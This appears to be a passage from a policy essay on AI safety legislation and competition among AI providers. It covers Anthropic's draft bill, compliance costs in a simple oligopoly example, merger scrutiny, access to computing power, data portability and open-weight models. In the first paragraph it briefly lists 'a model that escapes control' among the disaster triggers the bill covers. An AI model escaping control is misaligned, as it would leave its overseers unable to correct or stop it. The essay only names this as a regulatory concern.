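Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. The framework behind it would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that a disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was foreseeable in the near future. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. Legislators should read such a draft with the company's interests in mind, although its size threshold would spare small rivals.

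Developers would pay for audits at first, and taxpayers would fund the agency unless it charged fees. Customers would also pay, through higher prices, if the cost drove out a provider. In the earlier market, three firms that choose their output without colluding each earn 40 per period before training costs. If training costs each firm 35, all three survive. If compliance adds 10 to each firm's costs, only two can survive, and the price rises from $4 to $4.67. Buyers then lose about 38 per period, nearly twice the 20 that the two remaining firms spend on compliance.

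A privately run scheme with the same requirements could push out the same firm. Whether a law is better therefore depends on who can influence the rules. Excluded rivals and customers can lobby Congress or challenge a regulator in court, but they may have no say in a private body. The government can also run an exchange of threat data itself. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI systems discover (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

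### Making collusion harder

Other measures would weaken collusion even if nobody could monitor the companies' talks. One is to block mergers between providers. By Menlo's market shares, if Anthropic bought a rival with 1 percent of enterprise API spending, the HHI would rise by 110 points, enough for US agencies to presume harm. The agencies would also need to examine deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology. They could allow a cloud company to invest in a provider on condition that staff who see the provider's computing orders can't share them with the investor's own AI team.

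Newcomers cannot undercut a cartel without access to computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance would protect competition in AI better than lawsuits after the harm. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which dealt with established companies' control of facilities their competitors needed. A comparable rule could forbid cloud companies to favour their own models when they allocate chips. But during a shortage, reserving chips for newcomers would leave fewer for other customers.

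The Trump administration has been wary of such intervention. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem and that the country was lucky to have at least five frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers can catch up cheaply also weakens the case for treating providers like utilities. Neither point would justify letting providers merge or shut out newcomers, since competition depends on followers being able to enter the market.

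Rules that make switching easier would interfere less with the companies. The 1996 act also required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. Chatbot users could have a similar right to export their conversations, files and instructions in a format that rival services can read. This would not much help a company whose software depends on one model's quirks, but it would cost providers little and reveal nothing about their prices.

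Open-weight models need protection from safety rules that only closed providers can meet. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the leading companies' safety concerns are genuine. He also believes that cheap open-weight rivals give these companies a commercial reason to want strict rules. Setting the same tests for equally capable models could avoid favouring either side. Open-weight developers should have to pass the tests for the most dangerous abilities before release, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards.
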